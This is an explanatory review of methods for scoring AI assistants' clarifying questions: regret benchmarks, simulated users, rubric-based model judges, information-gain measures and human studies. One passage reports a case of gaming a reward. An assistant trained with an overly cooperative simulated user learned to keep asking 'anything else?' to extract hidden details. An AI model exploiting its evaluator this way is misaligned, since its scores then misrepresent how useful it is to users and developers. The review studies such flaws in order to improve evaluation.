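K2-Think V2 found the right intent almost as often as GPT-4.1, yet their rewards differ by 4.9. About nine tenths of that gap comes from the token penalty. K2-Think V2's penalty was 40 times GPT-4.1's, but it asked only 3.4 times as many questions, so the number of questions explains little of the difference. K2-Think V2 is a reasoning model, and its written reasoning may account for much of the rest. Ta and colleagues don't state the weight on tokens or whether reasoning counts. If it does, the reward combines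 the user's effort with computation that the user has no reason to mind, since they never read the reasoning.

If each of K2-Think V2's questions had been penalized as much as GPT-4.1's, its reward would have been about −0.12. That would still be the lowest of any model tested, because it asked about four questions while most models asked one or two. It did ask questions poorly, but its score of −4.24 greatly exaggerates how poorly. Llama 4 Scout is a cleaner example of what success rates don't measure. It found the right intent as often as GPT-4.1, and neither model was using a reasoning mode, but it asked nearly twice as many questions and incurred over six times the penalties.

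Regret in this benchmark is how far a model's reward falls below that of a reference planner, a program that chooses among the semantic actions. The planner knows the list of possible intents and the variables that separate them, while the model sees only the request. For most models, reward and regret add up to almost exactly 1, so regret ranks the models almost exactly as reward does. The sum also means that the planner must identify nearly every intent with almost no deduction from its reward, which a model writing ordinary sentences can't match.

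Normalised regret is more informative. It is 0 for a model that does as well as the planner and 1 for one that does no better than answering at once. GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 and Llama 4 Scout 0.97, so Llama's two questions per request were barely worth asking under these costs.

### What an exact score requires

Both benchmarks can compute a question's worth because their designers chose tasks that a program can represent. Ask2Decide needs a solver that can find the best plan with and without each fact. In two of its largest tasks the solver couldn't prove which plan was best, so Tang and colleagues could only give a range for each regret. RegretBench needs a complete list of intents and a variable for every difference between them, and an open-ended request like the Valentine's card has neither.

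Ta and colleagues also removed requests with one overwhelmingly likely meaning, and for the rest they drew the user's intent at random. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it leaves out a large part of the skill, which is knowing when not to ask. Every remaining request needs a question, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would ask an unnecessary one, such as which Rochester a user means when the one in New York is by far the most likely.

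Language models also affect the scores, even though none of them grades a question's wording. In Ask2Decide, the model that plays the operator decides which facts a question was about. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that RegretBench's matching software may mark a useful question as unsupported. In one set of instructions, they warn models against asking "Which person do you mean?" when the models could ask about an occupation or a period. A real user could easily answer the broader question, and the answer might resolve all the ambiguity at once.

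### How the answerer changes the score

A question's worth also depends on the reply. Toles and colleagues gave the same human-written questions to answering models of different sizes, and the questions recovered between 64% and 93% of the loss, depending on the model. In RegretBench, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly identical rewards with a cooperative simulated user (0.566 and 0.565). With a simulated user that sometimes contradicted itself, they scored 0.40 and 0.49, a difference that tests with only cooperative users would have missed.

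Tang and colleagues studied how people reply by having 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the assistant. Participants received the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work. Their replies were shorter than those of a default simulated operator, a language model with simple instructions.

People and the default simulator differed most in how they replied to a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, while the simulator withheld that fact only 7% of the time. An assistant that receives the fact along with the rejection can fix its plan without asking a good question.

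This made the task look harder at the start and slightly easier at the end. With the default simulator, 48.5% of initial plans and 6.1% of final plans broke a rule, compared with 32.9% and 7.6% with people.

Tang and colleagues then built CalOp, a simulated operator calibrated on the human sessions. On each turn, a program uses the participants' habits to choose a type of reaction, a length and a limit on the number of facts. One call to a language model picks the facts the question was about, and another writes the reply. CalOp withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time. Across 11 measures, its replies were about twice as close to people's as the default simulator's were.

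It is less clear that CalOp makes benchmark scores more accurate. Final plans were about as good with CalOp as with people, but this was also true of the default simulator, within the margin of error. The main score depends on the initial plan, and CalOp may have made initial plans less like those produced with people. People had led to fewer initial plans that broke a rule than the default simulator did, but in a separate run on 24 tasks, CalOp led to 16 such plans and the default simulator to 14.

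Larger studies of customer service tasks also found that simulators distort results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to give complete information early. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

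*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied between 67.0% and 75.9% when only the model playing the user changed. The simulators also represented some people better than others, with the gap between simulated and real success rates averaging 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

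A simulator that is too helpful can make bad questions look good. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulated user treated "anything else?" as a cue to reveal the next hidden detail, and the assistant learned to keep asking it. The researchers then trained with a stricter simulator. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user similarly discourages repetition by counting each hidden detail only once, so an assistant gets no credit for asking about it again.

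*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends first using simulators to compare assistants, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The human sessions for Ask2Decide can't provide that check because they all used the same assistant.

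## How reliable are rubrics and model judges as graders of questions?

When a task has no solver and no complete list of intents, a person or a model has to read each question and judge it. The judge is often a language model with a rubric, because a model can grade thousands of questions cheaply.

Researchers can check a judge's grades against the grades people give, or against what happened after the user answered. A judge can agree with people and still fail to predict which questions help, because people can be wrong about that too. In the earlier task about door-to-door rides, only vehicle 1's deadline changed the best plan, so a person and a model who both preferred the question about vehicle 2 would agree on the wrong question.

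### What the judge reads and grades

Some judges get very short instructions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* gives its judge a dialogue and several candidate questions, and tells it to rank the questions by "quality and relevance" and score each from 0 to 10, without defining quality.

Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, use a much more detailed rubric for questions about vague web searches. Their judges grade each question from 1 to 10 on seven qualities:

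- **Clarification:** does it ask for missing information that would resolve the ambiguity?
- **On-topic:** is it about the subject of the search?
- **Specificity:** does it focus on a particular aspect?
- **Usefulness:** would the answer improve the system's response?
- **Clarity:** is the wording easy to understand?
- **Complexity:** does it bring in technical terms or assumptions that the user didn't mention?
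- **Overall quality**

Usefulness, as defined here, is close to value of information, but the judge only estimates it from the wording.

The judges, which Siro and colleagues call CrowdLLM, are three copies of GPT-4o, one told to be strict, one typical and one lenient. Their grades are averaged to imitate a small crowd. The judges graded human-written questions and questions from four automatic systems. The most successful system was GPT-Temp, in which GPT-4 wrote 30 candidates per search at settings that vary its output, then kept the ten it rated highest for relevance and clarification. GPT-Baseline wrote ten questions per search and kept them all. GPT-Temp had an advantage with the judges because a related model had already selected its questions by similar criteria.

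### Do judges agree with people?

The three copies of GPT-4o agreed closely with each other. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 depending on the quality being graded and the system. Their agreement is weak evidence that the grades are right, since copies of one model are likely to share its biases.

To compare the judges with people, Siro and colleagues had 30 crowdworkers rank five questions at a time, one from each source, from most to least helpful. Both the workers' rankings and the judges' combined grades put GPT-Temp first and the human-written questions last. This makes it unlikely that GPT-Temp's lead came only from the way it selected its questions. But this compares only five sources, and a random order would get both first and last place right one time in 20. The judges could also have misjudged many individual questions and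 still ranked the same sources first and last.

Siro and colleagues did compare individual judgements of the simulated users' answers. People and model judges each chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The two groups agreed 75% of the time on overall quality, 68% on usefulness and only 53% on naturalness. Yet naturalness was the quality on which people agreed most with other people (89%) and model judges agreed most with other model judges, so the two groups had consistent but different ideas of what sounds natural.

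Another common check is to have people repeat the judge's comparisons. Yang and colleagues showed GPT-5 a user's request and two outputs, one from their own system, CLAIM, and one from a rival, and had it pick a winner or call a tie. Three experts and a group of ordinary users then judged 100 samples per rival in the same way. People and GPT-5 both generally preferred CLAIM, though there were more ties when the rival was a strong model. Both judged how helpful the output looked, not what happened after a user replied.

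### When the judge has an answer key

Judging is easier when the judge knows what the assistant should have asked. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,142 scientific computing tasks with either information removed or a contradiction added. An assistant asks a simulated user up to about ten questions, then writes a complete specification of the task. The judge receives the conversation, the specification and a list of the deliberate omissions or contradictions.

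To check the judges, an expert graded 80 of these conversations with the same rubric, without seeing the judges' grades. This table gives the range of agreement for three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6):

| What the judge decides | Same verdict as the expert | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the specification fix every planted problem? | 87.5% | kappa 0.64–0.70 |
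| Did the assistant also raise every problem with the user? | 71–76% | kappa 0.47–0.55 |
| Is the assistant consistent with what the user said? | 69–85% | kappa 0.10–0.22 |
| Did it explicitly point out the contradictions? | 45–53% | kappa 0.14–0.19 |
| Does the specification keep the user's intent? | 51–68% | kappa 0.05–0.09 |
| What share of the planted problems did it ask about? | – | rank correlation 0.90–0.97 |
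| What share of its questions were about planted problems? | – | rank correlation 0.90–0.95 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On some measures, most conversations got the same verdict, so graders would often agree by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expert on consistency 84% of the time, but its kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

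The judges did best on the last two rows, which are most directly about the questions. These measures mainly require the judge to match each question to a list of known gaps. The high correlations show that a model can do this matching reliably, but not that it could recognise a good question without the list. The list can also be unfair to the assistant, because asking a sensible question about something else counts against the assistant.

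Even with the list, judges sometimes disagreed about whether the assistant had raised a problem. In one conversation, the user wanted to apply Bernoulli's equation to a hydraulic jump, a sudden rise in the water level of a fast-flowing channel. The equation assumes no energy is lost, but a hydraulic jump loses a lot. The assistant pointed this out and asked how to account for the loss. The expert and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it credit, but GPT-5.2 gave it none, apparently because the assistant's next question was about something unrelated. With only one expert, it's hard to know how often two people would disagree about such cases.

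*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* has a similar weakness. Its judge, which has the user's full request, grades dialogues about supply chains from 1 to 5. The assistant averaged 4.48 for the relevance of its questions and 4.25 for their clarity, but nobody checked those grades. The paper's author checked the judge only on completeness, by grading 50 of the 200 dialogues, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.87. Completeness measures whether the assistant tried to clarify every missing detail, so grading it again means comparing the dialogue with a list. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also played the assistant, the user and the judge.

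### Making judges agree with each other

When model judges disagree, a natural response is to make the rubric clearer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether this also brings the judges' grades closer to people's. The study covered news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues, but not clarifying questions, so it is only general evidence about rubrics.

Five judges from three companies graded the texts. Han and Kim found the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them. For the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's alpha). Their rank correlation with expert ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494, a difference well within the margin of error. For the other two kinds of text, neither measure clearly changed.

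Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting committed the judges to one reading of an unclear phrase, and that the experts may have read it differently. The same could easily happen when judges grade questions. If a rubric defined "relevant" as "about the user's trip", every judge would approve of asking the London traveller whether the trip is for work or holiday, though the answer wouldn't change the booking. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear phrases, and using human grades or the original instructions to decide what those phrases should mean.

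A model judge can also apply a rubric correctly in its explanation and still record the wrong verdict. In a preliminary test, one criterion was supposed to fail any response that asked the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that a response consisting only of questions failed the criterion, but then marked the criterion as met.

### Do higher grades mean better results?

Siro and colleagues tested whether the questions also improved web searches. They added each question and a simulated answer to the original search, then measured how well four search methods ranked the relevant pages. This table gives the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant pages near the top of the first ten results, alongside the judges' average grade for usefulness:

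| | GPT-Temp | GPT-Baseline | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness grade (out of 10) | 8.4 | about 4.6 | 4.2 |
| BM25, which matches words | 0.298 | 0.276 | 0.280 |
| BERT | 0.498 | 0.462 | 0.385 |
| T5 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.629 |
| Llama-Ranker | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.622 |

GPT-Temp's searches were the best or tied for best with every method, so the judges were right to grade it highest. But the grades are a poor measure of how much the questions helped. GPT-Temp's grade was almost four points above GPT-Baseline's, yet its searches were better by at most 0.036. GPT-Baseline's searches beat those with the human-written questions by more than 0.07 with three of the four methods, though its grade was less than half a point higher. With the fourth, BM25, the human-written questions did slightly better.

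The searches also included the question's text, which complicates the comparison. Most of GPT-Temp's questions list several options, and these options can add useful search terms even if the answer adds nothing.

Ranking also depended on the answers. One user searched for "defender" and wanted information about the Land Rover Defender. The human-written question was whether they meant a television series. A human answerer said no and named the Land Rover, while the simulated user said only that they wanted "a specific vehicle model". Using human answers to the human-written questions raised the ranking score by 0.007 to 0.027, depending on the search method. A judge that grades only the question can't predict whether the answer will be specific or vague.

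A much larger test looked at individual questions. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, used transcripts of 3,000 real doctor's visits. A model drafts either a clinical note or a list of diagnosis codes, asks a question, and revises the draft after a simulated clinician replies. This produced 21,309 questions, each with a measured change in the quality of the draft. A judge also graded the questions from 0 to 5 on rubrics that clinical experts had helped to develop. These are the correlations with the change in quality:

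| Feature | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Confidence of the answer | +0.164 |
| Mental effort the question requires | +0.072 |
| Redundancy | −0.054 |
| How critical the information is | +0.052 |
| How answerable the question is | +0.023 |
| Specificity | no significant effect |

The best predictor, which describes the answer rather than the question, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in results, and each of the others accounts for about 0.5% or less. Most of these correlations are statistically significant, but with over 21,000 questions, even a tiny effect would be significant.

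The judge's grades may still be useful. Even a perfect estimate of a question's expected value would predict single results imperfectly. The figures also combine two tasks with different scales. The average question raised the score by 1.6 points for notes and 5.5 for codes. Several grades together might also predict more than any one of them.

The same grade can also mean different things in different tasks. Cohen and colleagues replayed the conversations but stopped each one at the first question whose grade for mental effort exceeded a set limit. For notes, questions graded 2 or below produced nearly all of the improvement. For diagnosis codes, the results kept improving as the limit rose to 4, because coding often depends on fine distinctions, such as which side of the body is affected. A rubric that favours easy questions would therefore suit the notes but not the codes.

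About 9% of the questions made the draft worse. Cohen and colleagues had a model sort these failures. The most common fault in the questions (39%) was asking for something the draft or transcript had already settled. In 40% of the failures, the clinician's reply added nothing new, but the system rewrote the draft anyway and introduced errors. Value of information is never negative for an asker that ignores useless answers, which this system didn't do.

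### What a judge can see and what it misses

A judge's main advantage is that it can assess how a question would feel to the person answering it. For the search "Tell me about atypical squamous cells", one of Siro and colleagues' systems asked which "cytopathological techniques" interested the user. An information score could rank this question highly if the simulated user knew the answer, but a judge can penalize it because many people wouldn't understand it. The judges gave this system's questions worse grades for complexity than human-written ones, averaging 3.5 compared with 1.9.

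However, complexity had almost no correlation with their grades for overall quality (0.08), while usefulness had a correlation of 0.90. The judges had noticed that some questions were hard to understand, but this hardly affected the overall grade. (The high correlation for usefulness is partly built in, because the judges saw their other six grades before giving the overall one.)

A judge can also recognise a tactless or intrusive question. Suppose the assistant booking the London flight asks, "Do you have a medical condition that makes mornings difficult?" The answer might help it choose between the morning and evening flights, so the question could have a positive EIG and VoI, but most people would rather be asked about arrival times. An information score can reflect that preference only if someone adds a penalty for intrusive questions. The rubrics of Siro and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues,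 and Somasekharan and colleagues have no separate grade for tact or privacy, so a judge using them may miss the problem too.

Judges can also miss redundancy simply because they may not see the earlier conversation. Siro and colleagues gave their judges only the search query and the question. That was enough for a single question, but in a longer conversation such a judge would approve a clear, relevant question that the user had already answered. Showing the judge the conversation and adding a grade for redundancy, as Cohen and colleagues did, should help.

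Judges have a harder time telling whether the answer to a question would change anything. Siro and colleagues also graded questions about official rules, such as who is eligible for a benefit. The human-written questions mostly checked whether the user met a specific condition, and the judges gave them 6.92 for usefulness, compared with 9.15 for GPT-5's more varied questions. But the right question depends on which conditions the rules set and which of them the user has already met, and a judge can't tell either from the request and the question alone. Siro and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers led to correct decisions, so it's unclear which questions deserved the higher grade.

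### Scoring the same questions both ways

Very few studies have compared the methods by applying both to the same questions. One of them, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, used a person as the judge. The annotator saw the remaining candidates, the conversation so far and two possible questions, and chose the question they thought would better narrow the possibilities. They chose the question with the higher EIG in 153 of 200 pairs (76.5%). Agreement was 72.3% when the two questions' EIG scores differed by less than 0.05 on a normalised scale, and 86.5% when they differed by 0.05 to 0.10.

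This shows that a careful reader can often recognise an informative question when they can see the candidates. But the annotator was told to judge how well each question narrowed the possibilities, which is what EIG measures. The result doesn't show that the more informative question was more useful, or that it would have scored higher on an ordinary rubric.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) compares a judge with a looser measure of information in software tasks with missing details. For the measure, it summarises what the assistant knew before and after its questions, turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the distance between the two lists. The paper calls this distance information gain, though a summary can change a lot in meaning even when no relevant uncertainty has been removed. The judge, GPT-4o, graded the user's answers from 1 to 5 for how specific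 and new they were.

Llama 3.1 did much worse than the other models on both measures. The judge's grades for the stronger models were all close to 4, so they barely distinguished them. Qwen 3 Coder did best on the distance measure, and it asked about six questions per task while Claude Sonnet 4 asked four. But Qwen completed only slightly more tasks (46% versus 41.8%), so the extra information seems to have made little difference.

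QUEST goes further by comparing judged salience and EIG with exam results. For clarifying questions, a fair comparison would need a rubric grade, an EIG, a VoI and a measured result for each question. Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark with hidden facts, would be a good place to start, because its solver has already computed how much not knowing each fact worsens the plan. Researchers could have judges who can't see the solver's results grade the models' questions, then check whether questions about facts that changed the best plan got higher grades than questions about look-alike facts that didn't.

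## Where do information scores disagree with what users value?

*Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares an information score, a model's grade and a measured result for the same questions. Its method, QUEST, takes questions a student might ask while reading a textbook and values each one by how much its answer helps in the exam. The information score was unrelated to the exam results, and people tended to find questions with high information scores less useful. Much of this apparently strong evidence against information scores comes from how the researchers computed the score and chose the questions for people to rate.

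### Scoring questions with an exam

In QUEST, language models play the student, the teacher and the examiner:

1. A model reads one section of a chapter and writes a question that should help a student understand it.
2. A second model answers the question from its general knowledge.
3. A simulated learner receives some of these questions and answers, but not the chapter, and takes the chapter's exam. Its instructions are to admit ignorance when the material doesn't cover an exam question.
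4. An examiner model grades each exam answer from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o-mini played every role. The chapters and exams came from college textbooks on microbiology, chemistry, economics, sociology and US history. The utility of a question and its answer (a "pair") is:

utility = ½ × (score with only this pair − score with nothing) + ½ × (score with all pairs − score with all the others)

Suppose the learner scores 20 with nothing to study, 26 with only this pair, 60 with every pair and 58 with every pair but this one. The pair adds 6 points on its own and 2 points when added to all the others, so its utility is ½ × 6 + ½ × 2, or 4 points. The formula has two parts because questions overlap. If two pairs teach the same fact, each helps on its own, but removing one doesn't lower the score. The formula gives exactly the Shapley value when there are only two pairs, but with more it includes only what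 a pair adds when the learner studies it first or last.

Lee and colleagues compared this utility with other properties of the questions, including salience, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 of how much a reader of the chapter needs the answer.

| Property of the question | Correlation with exam utility |
|---|---|
| Expected information gain (EIG), as they estimated it | −0.022 |
| Judged salience | 0.097 |
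| Depth of thinking required, from recall to creation | 0.120 |
| Similarity in meaning to the closest exam question | 0.250 |

The correlation for EIG is indistinguishable from zero, and the correlation for salience is so small that a high salience grade predicts almost nothing about the exam. For example, "What happens to the charge of an atom when it gains or loses electrons?" had high salience but low utility, while a request for the twelve principles of green chemistry had low salience but high utility.

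The exam results are also noisy, which would weaken any correlation with them. On the sociology chapters used for testing, the learner scored 61% with nothing to study, despite instructions to admit when it didn't know an answer. It scored 61% again after studying questions and answers on every section, so there was hardly any improvement to attribute to good questions. In economics, by contrast, the score rose from 0.3% to 40%. One sociology question with high utility asked why people forget where they put their old electronics, which seems unlikely to help on an exam.

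### A flawed estimate of information gain

Lee and colleagues estimated the EIG by showing a language model the chapter and the question, and measuring the entropy of its prediction for the first token of the answer. They then added the actual first token and measured the entropy of its prediction for the second token. The score was the first entropy minus the second.

This is at best a realised gain, because it uses one actual answer. More seriously, the two entropies measure uncertainty about different things. Suppose the model is certain that an answer will begin with "The", and eight words are equally likely to follow. The first entropy is 0 bits and the second is 3, so the question scores −3 bits. If an answer is equally likely to begin with "Yes" or "No", and a comma is sure to follow, the question scores 1 bit. The score therefore depends on how English sentences begin. Several of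 the paper's averages are negative, which is impossible for a true EIG.

The estimate also describes the wrong reader, because the model predicts the answer with the chapter in its input, while the learner takes the exam without it, and neither entropy measures anything about the exam.

A fairer test would treat the correct exam answers as the unknown and measure how much each pair raises the probability the learner assigns to them. With a logarithmic reward, this measure would be both an information gain and a value of information (VoI), as in Bernardo's result. It should follow the exam results much more closely, because it would measure nearly the same thing.

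QUEST also differs from clarification because a teacher answers the student's questions, and nobody has a hidden intent or loses patience. The experiment shows that a score can be worthless when it measures information about the wrong unknown, but it doesn't show that EIG is a bad criterion for clarifying questions.

### What the volunteers found useful

Lee and colleagues also asked eight volunteers, all with a background in computer science, to take the learner's place. The volunteers read a section of a textbook, saw three questions with their answers, and tried to solve related exam problems. They then rated how useful each question had been. One question had a high exam utility, one a high salience and one a high EIG, and none of them was in the top 20% on either of the other scores. The researchers collected 107 sets of ratings:

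| Score used to choose the question | Average usefulness (1–5) | Average rank (1 is best) | Correlation of the score with usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam utility | 3.96 | 1.71 | 0.321 |
| Judged salience | 2.97 | 2.04 | −0.007 |
| EIG, as estimated | 3.00 | 2.25 | −0.219 |

The exam utility result suggests that a simulated learner can partly predict which questions people find helpful. But the volunteers were told to consider how much each question helped with the exam problems, which is close to what exam utility measures.

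The negative correlation for EIG comes largely from how the researchers chose the questions. They excluded any high-EIG question that also had a high exam utility, so high-EIG questions in this sample tended to be less useful. The average ratings in the table alone imply a correlation of about −0.2 between a question's usefulness and whether it was chosen for its EIG. In a random sample of questions, the correlation might well be close to zero.

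### Clarifying questions in web search

Older evidence from web search concerns actual clarifying questions. Microsoft's Bing can respond to a vague query with a question and a few clickable answers. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, studied two collections of these questions, MIMICS and MIMICS-Duo, in which people had labelled about 1,600 examples as good, fair or bad.

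Some of the labels fit an information score well. In MIMICS-Duo, people labelled 65% of the questions with two answer options as good, compared with 75% for three options, 84% for four and 85% for five. A choice between two options can yield at most 1 bit, and a choice among five at most 2.3. In MIMICS, however, questions with three options did best. People also found clarification more useful after short queries, which tend to leave more uncertainty about what the user wants.

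Rahmani and colleagues conclude that specific questions are better than generic ones, but their evidence is mixed. The very general wording "What would you like to know about …?" was labeled good 94% of the time in MIMICS and 75% of the time in MIMICS-Duo. Any specific content must have come from the options below the question. Some wordings probably also appeared only a few times, since "What are you trying to do?" was never labeled good in one collection and always labeled good in the other.

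The researchers also showed 50 examples to seven experts and asked what makes a clarifying question useful. The experts stressed natural wording and relevance to the query, and put coverage, meaning how many aspects of the query a question addresses, near the bottom. An information score ignores how natural the wording is, and it can favour a question that covers many meanings at once. But the experts judged only the questions, so their answers don't show whether natural questions led to better search results than awkward ones.

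### Which questions people choose

Psychologists have studied human questions in tasks where they could calculate the value of every possible question. *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) compared information gain with probability gain, the expected rise in the chance of a correct guess. Participants sorted pictures of plankton into two species. At first they saw the whole animal, but later they could uncover only one feature, such as the eye or the claw, before guessing.

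In one version, 70% of the animals belonged to species A. A yellow eye never occurred in A and occurred in 24% of B. A light claw occurred in 57% of A and never in B. (The body parts varied between participants.)

| | Eye | Claw |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.135 bits | 0.280 bits |
| Correct guesses after looking | 77.2% | 70% |

Checking the claw yields twice as much information on average as checking the eye, but it doesn't improve the guess. A light claw makes species A certain, and a dark claw leaves A very slightly more likely than B, so the best guess is A either way. Checking the eye can improve the guess, because a yellow eye changes it from A to B.

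After hundreds of practice trials, 82% of participants preferred the eye, the feature with the higher probability gain. Across four versions of the task, 82% to 97% preferred the feature with the higher probability gain. But when people read the same probabilities as percentages in a written puzzle, only 27% chose the equivalent of the eye, and most chose the more informative feature.

People can therefore recognise information that wouldn't change their decision, at least after long practice. Someone rating an assistant's question has rarely seen hundreds of similar cases, so they are more like someone who reads the written puzzle. They may rate a question highly because its answer is interesting, even if the answer wouldn't change their decision.

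The questions people ask also differ from the ones they prefer. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) studied this with a version of Battleship that has three ships on a 6-by-6 grid. The researchers showed 40 people 18 partly uncovered boards and let them ask one question about each. They scored the 605 usable questions by EIG and by "expected savings", the number of mistakes the answer should prevent when the player fills in the rest of the board. Expected savings is the VoI for this task.

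Only 3% of the questions people asked were useless, but the best ones were rare. How often people asked a question had a correlation of only 0.16 with its EIG and 0.04 with its expected savings. The most common question, almost a third of the total, was about the length of a particular ship. Only 8% of questions asked for the location of one tile of a ship, which often yields much more information.

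A second group of 45 people ranked six of these questions for each board. Their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with EIG and 0.78 with expected savings. The researchers had picked questions that differed widely in EIG, which made the ranking easier, but the contrast with the first experiment is still striking. When Rothe and colleagues modelled each person's choices, expected savings gave the better fit for 36 of the 45. A question can rule out many boards without helping the player much. For example, learning the length of the red ship hardly helps a player who has no idea where the ship is. In a third experiment, people received the answer to their chosen question and earned money for filling in the board correctly. The correlations were 0.87 for EIG and 0.86 for expected savings.

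People seem to find it harder to think of a good question than to recognise one. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) suggest a possible explanation, which is that people may think of a few questions and ask the best one. Their system works similarly, drafting a few questions with a language model and keeping the one with the highest EIG. With only five drafts, its questions were about as informative as people's, except that people's best 10% to 20% were better. The average human question yielded 1.27 bits, while the best ones for each Battleship board averaged 3.61. The similarity between the system's results and people's doesn't prove that people choose questions this way.

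These results are a reason not to use human questions as the standard. A model trained to ask what people ask, like the network that Rao and Daumé trained on forum comments, would learn to ask questions that people wouldn't rank first. Some human questions may also serve purposes that the score doesn't measure. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (2023) examines tens of thousands of guessing dialogues about photographs and finds questions with no EIG at particular points in the game. A player might ask such a question to confirm a guess, which is sensible if an earlier answer could have been wrong.

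### When users approve too easily

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives a reason for caution about treating user satisfaction as the best standard for questions, even if people are good at recognising useful ones. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response, and the other half received the response directly.

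Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether the user would install it or have someone else do it. The researchers assembled the responses from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. One of the three responses met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For instance, the assistant might recommend a lock that users could install themselves, as the user had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the response with the requirements listed on the screen.

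| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a response with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions asked for fewer changes to suit their taste (11% of responses, compared with 19% in the other group), because the response already suited it. They rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. But they also accepted more mistakes than the other group, even though they reported no more trust in the assistant.

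People who had answered questions were more likely to accept both correct and mistaken responses, but they were not noticeably worse at telling them apart. In both groups, the acceptance rate was a little over 20 percentage points higher for correct responses than for mistaken ones. Whether the greater acceptance does more harm than good depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how much they matter. Two thirds of the responses in the experiment contained a mistake, which is far more than most users would tolerate.

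The extra acceptance was concentrated in responses with a mistake in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. Participants accepted 60% of these responses, and 43% of responses with a mistake elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel the matter is settled. People may also read a paragraph less critically when it reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the responses always followed the users' answers.

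Participants did not have to live with the lock or apartment they chose, so people might check more carefully when making real decisions. Even so, satisfaction measured right after a conversation would have favoured the assistant that asked questions, and would not have shown that its users missed more mistakes.

### Would value of information settle the disagreements?

Information scores and users can disagree for several reasons, and subtracting a cost from the VoI would remove only some of them.

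Irrelevant information is the easiest case to handle. The colour of the plankton's claw has a VoI of zero when every mistake counts equally, because the best guess is the same whatever the colour. A penalty for asking is needed only to stop the assistant from asking questions with zero VoI. The scorer also needs a correct list of the available actions, because if the user could decline to guess, knowing that the animal was certainly from species A might be valuable.

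VoI also accounts for stakes, provided that someone supplies realistic losses. Its scores still won't always match users' ratings, because users already know their own answer. In the meal example, nine users in ten can eat nuts, so the question about nuts doesn't help them. Suppose they rate it 2 out of 5 and the others rate it 5, while everyone rates the question about water 3. The question about nuts then averages only 2.3, although its VoI is four times that of the question about water. VoI ranks the two questions correctly despite the ratings, because a five-point scale can't show how much worse an allergic reaction is than the wrong water.

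The natural way to account for effort is to include a penalty in the score, but the penalty has to vary with the question. Choosing between morning and evening takes a second, while finding a passport's expiry date may mean searching the house. Rothe and colleagues note that a question's utility can include how hard it is to answer, though their own scores leave this out. Well-designed questions may take little effort. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, only 17% of the people who answered questions agreed that the questions had required extra effort. Those questions offered two options and listed the advantages and disadvantages, so the figure is weak evidence about open questions.

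Users may be willing to make the effort to answer a question but unable to answer it. A scorer can account for this by including "I don't know" among the possible replies. Suppose a question would be worth 2 if everyone could answer it, but only one user in four can. If the other users' "I don't know" reveals nothing about what they need, the question is worth 0.5. If a question must be worth more than 0.6 to justify asking it, the assistant shouldn't ask this one. A scorer that assumed everyone could answer would rate it 2, so the assistant would ask it and annoy the three in four users who can't answer.

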